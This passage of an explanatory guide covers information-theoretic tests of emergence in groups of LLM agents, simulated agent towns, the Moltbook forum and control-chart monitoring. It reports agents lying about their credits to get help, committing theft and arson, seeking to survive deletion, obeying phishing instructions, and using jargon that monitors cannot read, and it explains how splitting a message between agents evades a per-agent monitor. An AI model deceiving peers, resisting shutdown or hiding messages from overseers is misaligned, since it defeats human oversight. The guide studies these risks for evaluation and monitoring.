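| From the first bit alone | 0 | 1 |
| From the second bit alone | 0 | 1 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 |
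| Redundancy | 0 | 1 |
| Synergy | 1 | 0 |

The unit error in the discount team has the same structure as the exclusive-or. Suppose each coder tosses a coin to choose between fractions and percentages. The price is right only if they choose the same unit. If we know only one coder's choice, the chance of a right price is still 50%, but if we know both, we can tell whether the price is right.

An older measure, interaction information, equals synergy minus redundancy for two sources. It is 1 for the exclusive-or and −1 for the copies, but it is 0 for a system with one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy, the same as for a system with neither.

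The decomposition has four unknown parts, but a tester can calculate only three quantities (the information from each source and from both together). In the two cases above, only one solution has no negative parts. In most others, the tester needs a definition of redundancy to calculate the rest. Williams and Beer define it as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes. Under a simpler definition, minimum mutual information, all the information from the source that carries less overall is redundant.

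### A formal definition of emergence

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, applied the decomposition to systems that change over time. Their sources are the present states of a system's parts, Xₜ, and the outcome is the system's later state. They also consider a feature V of the whole, such as the sum or average of the parts. The feature is "causally emergent" if it carries information about the future that no single part carries:

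Unique(Vₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) > 0

Causal emergence, despite its name, is about prediction and doesn't establish a cause. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergy about its future. A tester can therefore look for synergy without knowing what the emergent feature is.

To illustrate the definition, suppose ten agents vote yes or no in every round, and each agent's votes look like coin tosses. The parity of the yes votes (whether their number is even or odd) stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time. No set of nine or fewer votes helps to predict the next round, but the parity of all ten gives about 0.53 bits of information about the next round's parity. The group therefore has an emergent feature that tests of single agents would miss.

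The result depends on what the tester counts as a part. If the tester treated all ten agents as one program, there would be only one part and nothing could be emergent.

### Riedl's three tests

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) turned this theory into tests for groups of language-model agents. In the formulas below, Xᵢ,ₜ is what agent i does in round t, and Vₜ is a signal that describes the whole group. The tests predict one round ahead.

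**Pairwise emergence capacity** measures how much synergy two agents' present actions carry about both agents' next actions:

I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ; (Xᵢ,ₜ₊₁, Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁)) = uniqueᵢ + uniqueⱼ + redundancyᵢⱼ + synergyᵢⱼ

The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs. This test needs no group signal, but it can miss synergy confined to a few agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 22 of them could have strong synergy without raising the median.

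**The practical criterion** compares how well the group signal predicts itself with how well the agents predict it one at a time:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

**The triplet test** uses two numbers. I₃ is the information that three agents together carry about the next group signal, and G₃ is what remains after subtracting the information from the best pair among them:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

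G₃ = I₃ − max(information from any two of the three)

The group's scores are medians over all triplets of agents, and a group of ten has 120 triplets. A positive G₃ shows that no pair of agents is enough, but this alone doesn't establish synergy, because the third agent may just have unique information.

### How redundancy can hide synergy

The practical criterion is popular because it is easy to calculate. *Greater than the parts* (2021) explains that such measures need only simple statistics about a few variables at a time. It adds that a positive score is enough to establish emergence under the formal definition, whichever definition of redundancy is used.

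A negative score, however, is inconclusive. Suppose three agents all copy one bit that almost never changes, and the group signal is that bit. The signal carries one bit about its own future, but each agent carries the same bit, so the formula subtracts it three times and gives 1 − 3 = −2.

Each agent might also have a second bit that looks random, while the three second bits together keep the same parity (an even or odd number of ones) from round to round. The group signal then consists of the shared bit and the parity, and it carries two bits of information about its future. Each of the three agents still predicts only the shared bit, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the group fails the test despite having one bit of synergy.

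*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding back n − 1 times the information shared by all n agents. Here the correction adds two bits, which gives the correct values of 0 for the three copying agents and 1 for the group with the parity.

The correction makes a large difference in groups of ten. For simulated birds in a rigid flock, it raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. For real fish in a school, the score rose from −0.01 to 0.98. Sas and colleagues had expected the fish to pass the original test because they visibly move as a group.

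### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tried the tests on a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues had designed for human groups. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many other agents there are or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents do badly at this game. If all ten start at 25, the total is 250. If that is too high, they all drop to 12, which gives 120. Because they move together, they can only reach multiples of ten, so they can never hit a target of 123. To succeed, some agents have to adjust while others stay put. The game is a good test of emergence because it requires this difference in behaviour, and because the agents exchange no messages, so a message network would have no links.

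Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

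An agent's state was its guess minus an equal share of the target, and the group signal was the total error. Riedl reduced both to high or low because the runs were too short to support finer categories.

To judge whether a score was more than chance, the study compared it with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which removes any lasting roles but keeps each round's total the same. Another rearranges blocks of rounds, which disrupts how one round leads to the next. The corrected score is the real score minus the median of the shuffled scores.

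### Less synergy, more alignment

The table shows the share of groups with significant pairwise synergy and, for the other two tests, the p-values for whether the corrected scores were above zero.

| Prompt | Pairwise synergy | Practical criterion | I₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% of groups | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 0.97 |
| Persona | 44% of groups | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.85 |
| Theory of mind | 18% of groups | p = 0.02 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

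Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group had some capacity for emergence, and that the theory-of-mind prompt turned them into coordinated collectives whose members complemented each other. The table supports only part of this conclusion. With that prompt, the agents' guesses predicted the group's next error much better. But these groups had the weakest evidence of synergy on the other two tests, and G₃ was around zero, so a third agent added nothing to the best pair. Riedl attributes their stability to alignment between pairs, which is closer to redundancy than to complementary roles, although in a separate test, agents with this prompt differed most consistently from one another.

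On the test of the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined the p-values of many groups, either all 600 or the 200 that had the same prompt. A combined test can detect an effect too weak to show up in any one group, but it also magnifies any small bias that the groups share. The effect was also small. After Riedl removed time trends, the median score was 0.07 bits, for a group signal that can carry at most one bit.

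The choice of comparison could reverse the conclusion. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed simple time trends, the plain and persona groups showed pairwise synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). When he instead removed the behaviour of simulated agents that only follow a midpoint search, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it (p = 0.025). He considers the second comparison stricter and more relevant, which is reasonable.

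The prompts made no significant difference to how often the groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their combination did (p = 0.014). In the regression, each additional unit of redundancy increased the benefit of synergy by 27% on the log-odds scale, and vice versa. This makes sense because agents in the game need to agree on the direction of the correction but must not all make the same one.

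This result is still only one association. Successful groups stop early, which gives unsuccessful ones more time to develop synergy, so Riedl measured both quantities over the first ten rounds. About 23% of the groups had finished by then, so he adjusted statistically for their absence. He also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy, but the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

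Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. All four showed pairwise synergy in the combined test. The combined test on the practical criterion was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or the small Llama 3.1 8B. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, a Qwen3 agent would reread the instructions repeatedly, because no whole number lies between 8 and 9. It did not account for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

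### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, proposed a general rule. A system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They apply the rule to parts of a language model and to people working with AI as well as to groups of agents. (Both have a stake in the proposal, since Riedl designed the guessing-game experiment and Rosas helped to develop the theory behind it.)

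The best argument for the rule is that current claims are too vague to dispute. If one developer writes that a team is "more than the sum of its parts" and another disagrees, they may mean different things. Under the rule, the first developer has to name the parts, the outcome, the time step and the definition of redundancy, and the second can repeat the calculation. The distinction is also useful in practice, because a higher success rate doesn't show whether agents contributed different information or repeated each other. If they repeated each other, an owner might be able to remove some of them.

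Riedl and Rosas regard the decomposition as a way to interpret simpler measures, not replace them. They admit that the theory doesn't determine which parts, outcome, time step or definition to use. They also list 14 things that researchers should report, including whether the software gives the right answer in cases with a known solution, such as the exclusive-or. Researchers could adopt the list even if they reject the rule.

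### Emergence without interaction

One objection is that the tests can find synergy between independent agents. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose 0 or 1, repeat that choice for many rounds and then toss again, each on its own schedule. The table omits the rare rounds in which a choice changes.

| Test | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, with the sum as the signal | 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 bits |
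| Practical criterion, with both choices as the signal | 2 − 1 − 1 | 0 bits |
| The same, with the correction by Sas and colleagues | 0 + 1 | 1 bit |
| Pairwise emergence capacity | 2 − 1 | 1 bit |

The first two rows differ only in the group signal. Using the sum as that signal makes two unconnected agents look emergent, because an agent's choice gives more information about the sum when the tester already knows the other agent's choice, and the formula counts the difference as synergy. The sum is still a natural signal to use, and Riedl's group error is also a sum.

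The last two rows depend on the definition of redundancy. Each agent carries one bit about the future, so both Williams and Beer's definition and minimum mutual information treat one bit as shared, even though the two bits are independent. The decomposition then assigns the remaining bit of the two-bit total to synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticised Williams and Beer's definition and offered an alternative. Riedl also checked his results with minimum mutual information, but this does little to rule out the error here because both definitions overestimate redundancy in the same way. The error grows with group size because the correction by Sas and colleagues multiplies any overestimate of redundancy by nine when there are ten agents.

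Comparisons with shuffled data can solve this problem only if the shuffle preserves each agent's habits. Riedl's main text describes a time shuffle that does so, but his appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together, which also breaks up the habits, so a habit could look like synergy. Shifting each agent's record by a different number of rounds would be a better control, because it would keep the habits and disrupt only the links between agents.

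Researchers have not agreed on a definition of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, and some of the properties that researchers want from a definition contradict each other. The choice of definition can change the result even in very simple cases. Suppose the discount team releases its code only if both coders' tests pass, and each passes half of the time. The two test results carry 0.5 bits of synergy about the release under Williams and Beer's definition, but 0.31 bits under another method, which Riedl and Rosas explain in detail.

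The rule can also exclude behaviour that most people would call emergent. If all the petrol stations in a town keep the same high price, and change it only occasionally and together, each station's price predicts future prices as well as all of them combined. The information is entirely redundant, so the rule would not count the behaviour as emergent, even if nobody programmed the stations to keep prices high. For an evaluator who wants to find harmful group behaviour, this is a more serious weakness than the disputes over definitions.

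### Short runs and large groups

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high, because chance patterns look like real ones. By a standard approximation, an estimate from 20 observed transitions between rounds is about 0.04 bits too high for two unrelated signals with two categories each. For the pairwise test, which has four combinations of present actions and four of next actions, the estimate of total information is about 0.32 bits too high, and part of this excess will look like synergy. The practical criterion has the opposite bias. In a group of ten, it adds one inflated estimate and subtracts ten, so the score is about 0.32 bits too low.

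These errors are several times larger than the 0.07 bits that Riedl found with the practical criterion. He used corrected estimates, and the shuffled data should have a similar bias, so subtracting their score should cancel it. But the result then depends heavily on using the right shuffle. His analysis of success had even less data, since ten rounds contain only nine transitions, and the pairwise test spreads them over 16 combinations.

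A full decomposition also becomes impossible for all but the smallest groups. The number of parts to calculate is 4 for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. Some definitions don't extend beyond two sources. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that one well-known definition produces negative parts when fitted into Williams and Beer's scheme for larger groups.

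Testers therefore fall back on pairs and triplets, which can miss the behaviour they are looking for. In the vote among ten agents, every pair and every triplet would score zero. The practical criterion would detect the pattern, with a score of about 0.53 bits, if the group signal were the exact number of yes votes. But if the tester reduced that number to high or low, as Riedl did with the group error, the score would fall to about 0.002 bits. The owner of a large team can reasonably use these tests to compare two versions of it, with the same signal and shuffles, but a score near zero is not good evidence that nothing has emerged.

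### Synergy can help or harm

Even a perfect measurement of synergy wouldn't show whether the synergy is desirable. The two coders who choose their units by coin toss have one bit of synergy about whether the price is right, and they charge the wrong price half the time. If both always use fractions, every price is right, so there is nothing left to predict and the synergy falls to zero. But in the guessing game, a group can rarely succeed without complementary guesses.

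Synergy also makes a group fragile. In the exclusive-or, losing either bit destroys all the information. A group with redundant copies can lose one and still work. The flat teams that survived lost messages in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues did so because the evidence reached the decision agent by two routes. But redundancy is harmful when the agents share a wrong answer, as a coder and a checker running on one model might.

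If one agent sends the encrypted letter and another sends the key, a monitor that reads each agent's output separately will miss the message, which can be read only by combining the two outputs. Two agents that each hold half of a customer's order and combine the halves correctly could produce the same amount of synergy. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to look at what the information is about and who benefits from it.

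## Long simulations and open populations of agents

Most of the tests described so far end when the agents finish a task, often within minutes. In a long simulation, agents share an environment for days or weeks, usually without a common goal. An agent can remember who cheated it last week, and it may have to trade, beg or steal to get something it needs. The group can pass laws and then break them. Small changes in behaviour also have time to build up, which researchers call drift. If the discount team worked together for a month, coder A might start ignoring coder B because of an old dispute. A test that starts every run with an empty memory would not reveal this.

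### The parts of a simulated town

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a simulation built by their employer, Emergence AI, a company that makes agents for businesses.

| Part | In Emergence World |
|---|---|
| World | A town with over 40 places, New York's weather, live news and internet access |
| Rules | A constitution that the agents can amend, and bans on violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding |
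| Agents | Ten, each with a role (such as conflict mediator), three kinds of memory and over 120 tools |
| Shocks | Events that the experimenters can introduce, such as a phishing attack or a sudden shortage |
| Record | A database of every action, message and vote |

Scarcity drives much of what happens. An agent loses energy constantly and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more by winning a grant that the others vote on, asking for gifts, or stealing. Agents can also vote to remove an agent, and any proposal needs the support of 70% of them.

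### Five towns, five outcomes

In the first study, published in May 2026, five copies of the town ran for 15 days. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts, which cover completed punches, thefts and arsons, come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
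|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The crime totals are hard to compare because the towns lasted different lengths of time. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini agents 683 in 15, so both averaged about 46 a day. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week.

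The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, while the town's records showed that it still had some. Another language model searched the logs for lies, and Akkil and colleagues then checked each suspected case against the records. They confirmed only 5 of the 16 suspected cases in the Gemini town. Some of the others were true accusations of theft or arson that the model had labelled as lies. The counts also overstate the number of separate incidents, because one false claim sent to five agents counts five times.

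The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Emergence AI describes this as a rubber stamp, but the voting rule may explain part of the high approval rate. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal passes as soon as six others vote for it. The average was 5.7 votes per proposal, close to the six needed. If voting stops once a proposal passes, agents that would have voted against it may never get to vote.

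In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached a natural limit or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation, based on the company's summary, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 91% of the violations, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

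### Did the Claude agents learn to break the rules?

Two agents in the mixed town, Kade and Lovely, ran on Claude. Lovely broke no rules, but Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour partly depends on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

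But Kade may have been provoked. All three violations came after Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice set fire to the library. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude town, so we can't tell how Kade would have reacted to such an attack there. A better test would put Claude agents in a town with one scripted arsonist, who would attack them in half of the runs and only other agents in the rest. If the Claude agents became violent only when attacked, they would be retaliating rather than copying their neighbours.

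The numbers are also small, with Kade committing three violations in 4,122 actions. An agent with that rate would have about a 26% chance of committing none in the 1,826 actions Kade took in the Claude town. The other nine agents in that town also committed no crimes, which strengthens the contrast, but the change in the mixed town still came from one agent's feud.

The Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere in the paper they praise the Claude agents for staying productive among a "high-violation majority". These descriptions contradict each other, since both refer to the same ten agents.

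### How much one run can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and report that the overall pattern was the same each time. They don't give the number of runs, and their figures come from one representative run per town. They make no statistical claims about which model is best.

A town of ten agents gives one independent result, not ten, because one early fight can draw in everyone else. Suppose testers run three Claude towns and three Grok towns, and three of the six survive. If the model made no difference, the chance that the survivors would be exactly the three Claude towns would be 1 in 20. With one town of each kind and one survivor, the chance that the survivor would be the Claude town would be 1 in 2.

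The reported consistency therefore makes the broad outcomes fairly believable, such as the survival of the Claude town and the collapse of the Grok town. It is much weaker evidence for the details. In the mixed town, Flora and Mira committed 114 and 102 violations, while Anchor, which ran on the same Gemini model, committed three. The gap could reflect their different roles or their different histories, and a second run might have had a different arsonist or none.

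Even the count for a single run is uncertain. The company's summary gives 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown includes Kade's threat, which is not a crime under the paper's own definition.

### What the town invited

The experimenters gave the agents separate tools for punching, stealing and arson. All three are labelled criminal in their descriptions, but the arson description also includes the instruction "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like a direction to an actor. Each agent also had a need for influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it before adding that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator's role was to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations".

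All the towns had the same tools and prompts, so these can't explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents none. But the tools and prompts probably raised the number of crimes, and some models may have treated the town as a game more readily than others. The crime rates are therefore a poor guide to what the same models would do in an office, where they would have no arson tool.

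Emergence AI concludes that neural networks alone can't reliably keep agents within limits, and that autonomous systems need a formally verified layer of safety. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, also promotes this approach, which he calls "neuroformal", according to Verdict.

None of the towns in the study had software that blocks forbidden actions, so the study didn't test this approach, and the Claude town had no crimes without it. Such software is a sensible precaution for other reasons, and it could have prevented every fire in the simulation. But the Claude agents' false claims of poverty would have been harder to block because the agents made them in ordinary messages.

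### Planted rumours and phishing

Emergence AI released a second study in September 2026. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight towns of ten agents that ran for up to 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mix of models. The Grok town, which ran on Grok 4.3, died out on the fourth day, much as the Grok town in the first study had. This makes the first result more credible, although both towns had similar rules.

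This time the experimenters introduced shocks. One was a false claim that human lawmakers were preparing to close the agents' world, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might end the experiment. In another scenario, agents accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group.

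In a phishing test, malicious instructions misled a group of ten agents. 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* reports that the agents leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and recruited other agents, and that the simulated central bank eventually burned down.

A planted event has a known starting point, so testers can trace its effects through the record, as in fault injection. They also need matching towns without the event to show that it caused what came later. Agents in the first study burned down buildings without any phishing, so a burned bank alone is weak evidence that a phishing attack caused the fire.

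The study's most widely reported finding was that the researchers could not understand about 55% of messages in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. For Qwen and Mistral, the share was less than 5% most of the time. Nitta sees clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent.

A simpler explanation is that the agents had developed jargon. In the GPT town, "clean null" came to mean that somebody had checked for a signal and found none, and agents used the phrase 863 times. Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. He has studied for two decades how such conventions arise, including in human groups and in models too simple to conceal anything.

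The share of messages that researchers can't understand depends on the readers as well as the agents. Anyone who joined a company's group chat two weeks after it started would also find much of it obscure. To test for concealment, researchers could tell some agents that humans read their messages and tell others that nobody does. If the agents were hiding something, the first group's messages should become harder to understand than the second group's. Jargon can make monitoring harder even if the agents aren't trying to hide anything.

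### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had no experimenter. Its agents ran on their owners' computers, with models and instructions the owners chose. Within days they were debating their own consciousness and had founded a religion, which many people took as a sign of emergent intelligence.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook came from humans. Security researchers had already found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and a flaw that let people post as any agent. Li's test relies on the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes each agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a human can prompt it at any time.

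The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the times between posts divided by their mean. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans. The remaining 29.9% were unclear.

These shares probably understate how many agents acted on their own. An agent that wakes every four hours doesn't have to post each time. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its wake-ups, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups scores 0.71, so it counts as unclear even if no human intervenes. It has to post on more than 75% of them to count as autonomous.

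A security breach also closed the forum for 44 hours. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 would have an average gap of six hours and a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. This otherwise perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced unless the analysis left out the shutdown.

Li uses the shutdown to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts. Timing had no significant relationship with two other possible signs of human influence, promotional content and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account.

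Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion, to their first authors and found signs of human involvement in four. But more than half of all the classified agents had irregular timing, so if six of them were drawn at random, four or more would be irregular about 44% of the time. Li's evidence is a good reason to doubt that these events were spontaneous, but it does not establish that humans staged them.

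Changes in the agents' instructions offer a more direct test. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict new rules changed the agents' behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and how often they voted for each other's posts. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that these came from the models. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as programmable personas, because their owners write the files that set their beliefs and how they communicate. An owner can therefore shape every post without prompting the agent by hand, which a test based on timing would miss.

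### Measuring 90,704 agents

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents from three weeks of the Moltbook archive. It examines the agents' roles, the spread of phrases, and joint work.

To find roles, they grouped agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions. The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. An agent's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance from the other members of its group and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. An agent with a = 1 and b = 10 scores 0.9.

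The average score of 0.91 mostly shows that inactive accounts resemble each other, because 93.5% of the agents were in a single group that did very little. It is therefore weaker evidence of distinct roles than such a high score would suggest. Only 77 agents were in the two groups of highly connected hubs. Researchers call this structure a core and a periphery.

Yee and Koh then looked for cascades, which they define as sets of posts by at least two agents that share a phrase of two to five words. The cascades' sizes were heavy-tailed, meaning that very large cascades were rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Above about 100 posts, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so for each doubling in size, about a third as many cascades were at least that large (2⁻¹·⁵⁷ ≈ 0.34).

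A shared phrase doesn't prove that one agent copied another. Two agents running on the same model may both write a common two-word phrase without having read each other's posts. Similarly, *MoltNet* (2026) reports that hostile posts early in a thread lead to more conflict later, but a divisive topic could cause both.

Yee and Koh assessed joint work by comparing 164 technical threads that had at least three participants with similar threads by single agents. The group threads did worse on average, with a Cohen's d of −0.88, meaning that the gap between the two averages was 0.88 times the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average group thread did worse than about 81% of the single-agent threads.

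Yee and Koh call this severe coordination overhead, but the threads weren't attempts at the same task, and Yee and Koh acknowledge that group threads may have involved harder problems. The scoring also favours posts that contain code. Code, tests and valid syntax make up 70% of the score, and the length and emotional tone of the comments make up the rest, so a group that solved a problem by explaining it clearly without code could score at most 0.3. Successful threads also had more participants than the others, an average of 21 compared with 9.4, which is hard to reconcile with coordination being the main obstacle.

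### A lake with a known limit

Smaller simulations can avoid some of these problems. In GovSim, the benchmark in which groups of agents share a lake or a pasture, the experimenters know how much the group can take without destroying the resource. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Five agents can take ten tonnes each every month indefinitely, or 600 tonnes a year in total. If they take 12 each, they empty the lake in the third month, having caught only 160 tonnes.

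A tester who knows the limit can tell whether a group did badly and by how much. There is no comparable standard for the 32 new articles in the Claude town's constitution, which could be a sign of good government or of too many laws. A small simulation is also easy to repeat. The best of the older models tested in GovSim had a 54% survival rate over many runs, whereas a single run could only have shown survival or collapse.

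A tester who measures only the catch in the lake simulation can't discover that agents would lie about their credits or take revenge on an arsonist. Such behaviour is easier to discover in a large simulation and then measure in a small one. To measure the Claude agents' false claims of poverty, for example, a tester could give agents known balances, let them ask each other for help, and count the lies over a few hundred runs.

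## Monitoring agent collectives in use

Researchers can read the whole record of a simulated town after the town collapses, but the owner of a working system has to notice trouble in time to stop it. Nobody can read every message as it arrives, so a monitor reduces the record to a few numbers or checks and alerts somebody when they look wrong. The table shows the five parts of the discount team's monitor.

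| Part | In the discount team |
|---|---|
| Record | Every message, tool call and file operation |
| Summary | The number of messages per day |
| Baseline | Ten ordinary days |
| Alarm rule | A day far outside the usual range |
| Response | The owner pauses the team and reads the day's traces |

The other parts can't make up for a weak record. The networks that Destefanis and Aste built left out files that agents read through the shell, so no alarm rule applied to those networks could detect a problem there. (The July 2026 Hugging Face incident, discussed later, is a real case of unreliable records.)

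### What to watch

Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems have catalogued patterns of interaction between agents that can cause harm even when each agent works as designed. The table lists five of these patterns, as described in Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, and gives an example of what an owner could measure for each.

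| Pattern | What happens | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Falling quality | Agents learn from other agents' output, and errors build up | Share of stored facts that match an outside source |
| Echo chamber | A group keeps repeating the same limited information | Share of an agent's information that comes from its own group |
| Concentration of power | A few agents influence many others | Share of decisions that depend on the busiest agents |
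| Strong coupling | One agent's error quickly changes what others do | Number of agents that change course within an hour |
| Shared resources | Agents compete for a limited supply | Total use compared with the supply |

Most of these measures describe the group. Suppose agents control 10,000 home batteries and start charging them when electricity falls below a certain price. Each agent saves its household money, and its individual record looks normal. Only the total shows that all of the batteries started charging in the same minute.

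The catalogue draws on published research and simulations. It helps an owner decide what to look for, but doesn't show how common each pattern is. (Secret cooperation is harder to measure and calls for the audits in the next section.)

### Control charts

A control chart tracks a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it moves outside limits based on the process's usual variation. Walter Shewhart developed the method about a century ago to find faults in factory production.

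Suppose the discount team sends 38, 41, 40, 39, 42, 40, 38, 41, 40 and 41 messages on ten ordinary days. The mean is 40, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the days typically differ from the mean, is 1.33. Shewhart charts usually set the limits three standard deviations from the mean, which here gives 40 ± 4, or 36 to 44. The chart would raise an alarm on a day with 52 messages but not on a day with 43. When the owner investigates the alarm, they may find that the coders have been reversing each other's fixes.

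If the daily counts follow a bell curve and the owner knows the true mean and standard deviation, 0.27% of ordinary days raise a false alarm, or about one a year. Ten days of counts give only rough estimates of both, which raises the rate to about 1.9%, or about seven false alarms a year. Wider limits would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

### Turning answers into positions

The number of messages can stay the same while their content changes completely. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) therefore presents a five-step method for building a chart from the agents' answers to a fixed set of questions.

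1. Put the same questions to every agent at regular intervals.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings.
3. Calculate how much each agent's answers at each time differ from every other agent's answers and from its own at other times. Then give each agent a position at each time, so that the distances between positions match these differences as closely as possible.
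4. Compare the whole group's positions at each time with its positions at every other time, and place the times along a line in the same way.
5. Plot the group's place on that line on a control chart.

The fourth step works like drawing a map from a table of distances. If the group changes by 1 between Monday and Tuesday, by 1 between Tuesday and Wednesday, and by 2 between Monday and Wednesday, the three days can be placed on a line at 0, 1 and 2. Real distances rarely fit a line exactly, so the line loses some information.

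A jump on the chart shows that the group's answers have changed, but not whether they have got worse or which agent changed. A separate chart for each agent would help the owner find the source but would also produce more false alarms. With 100 agents, hourly checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per check, the owner would get six or seven a day.

### Why a fixed baseline fails

Helm and colleagues tested the method on five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The other ten, such as those about the weather, had answers that each had a 4% chance of changing in every round. Every agent started with a different share of the answers and had to learn the rest from the other agents.

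In a comparison, agents that didn't replace outdated answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so the agents had to drift to do their job. With fixed limits calculated from rounds 100 to 300, the chart later raised repeated false alarms.

They then recalculated the mean and limits every round from the previous 200 rounds. These adaptive limits moved with the group, and most false alarms disappeared.

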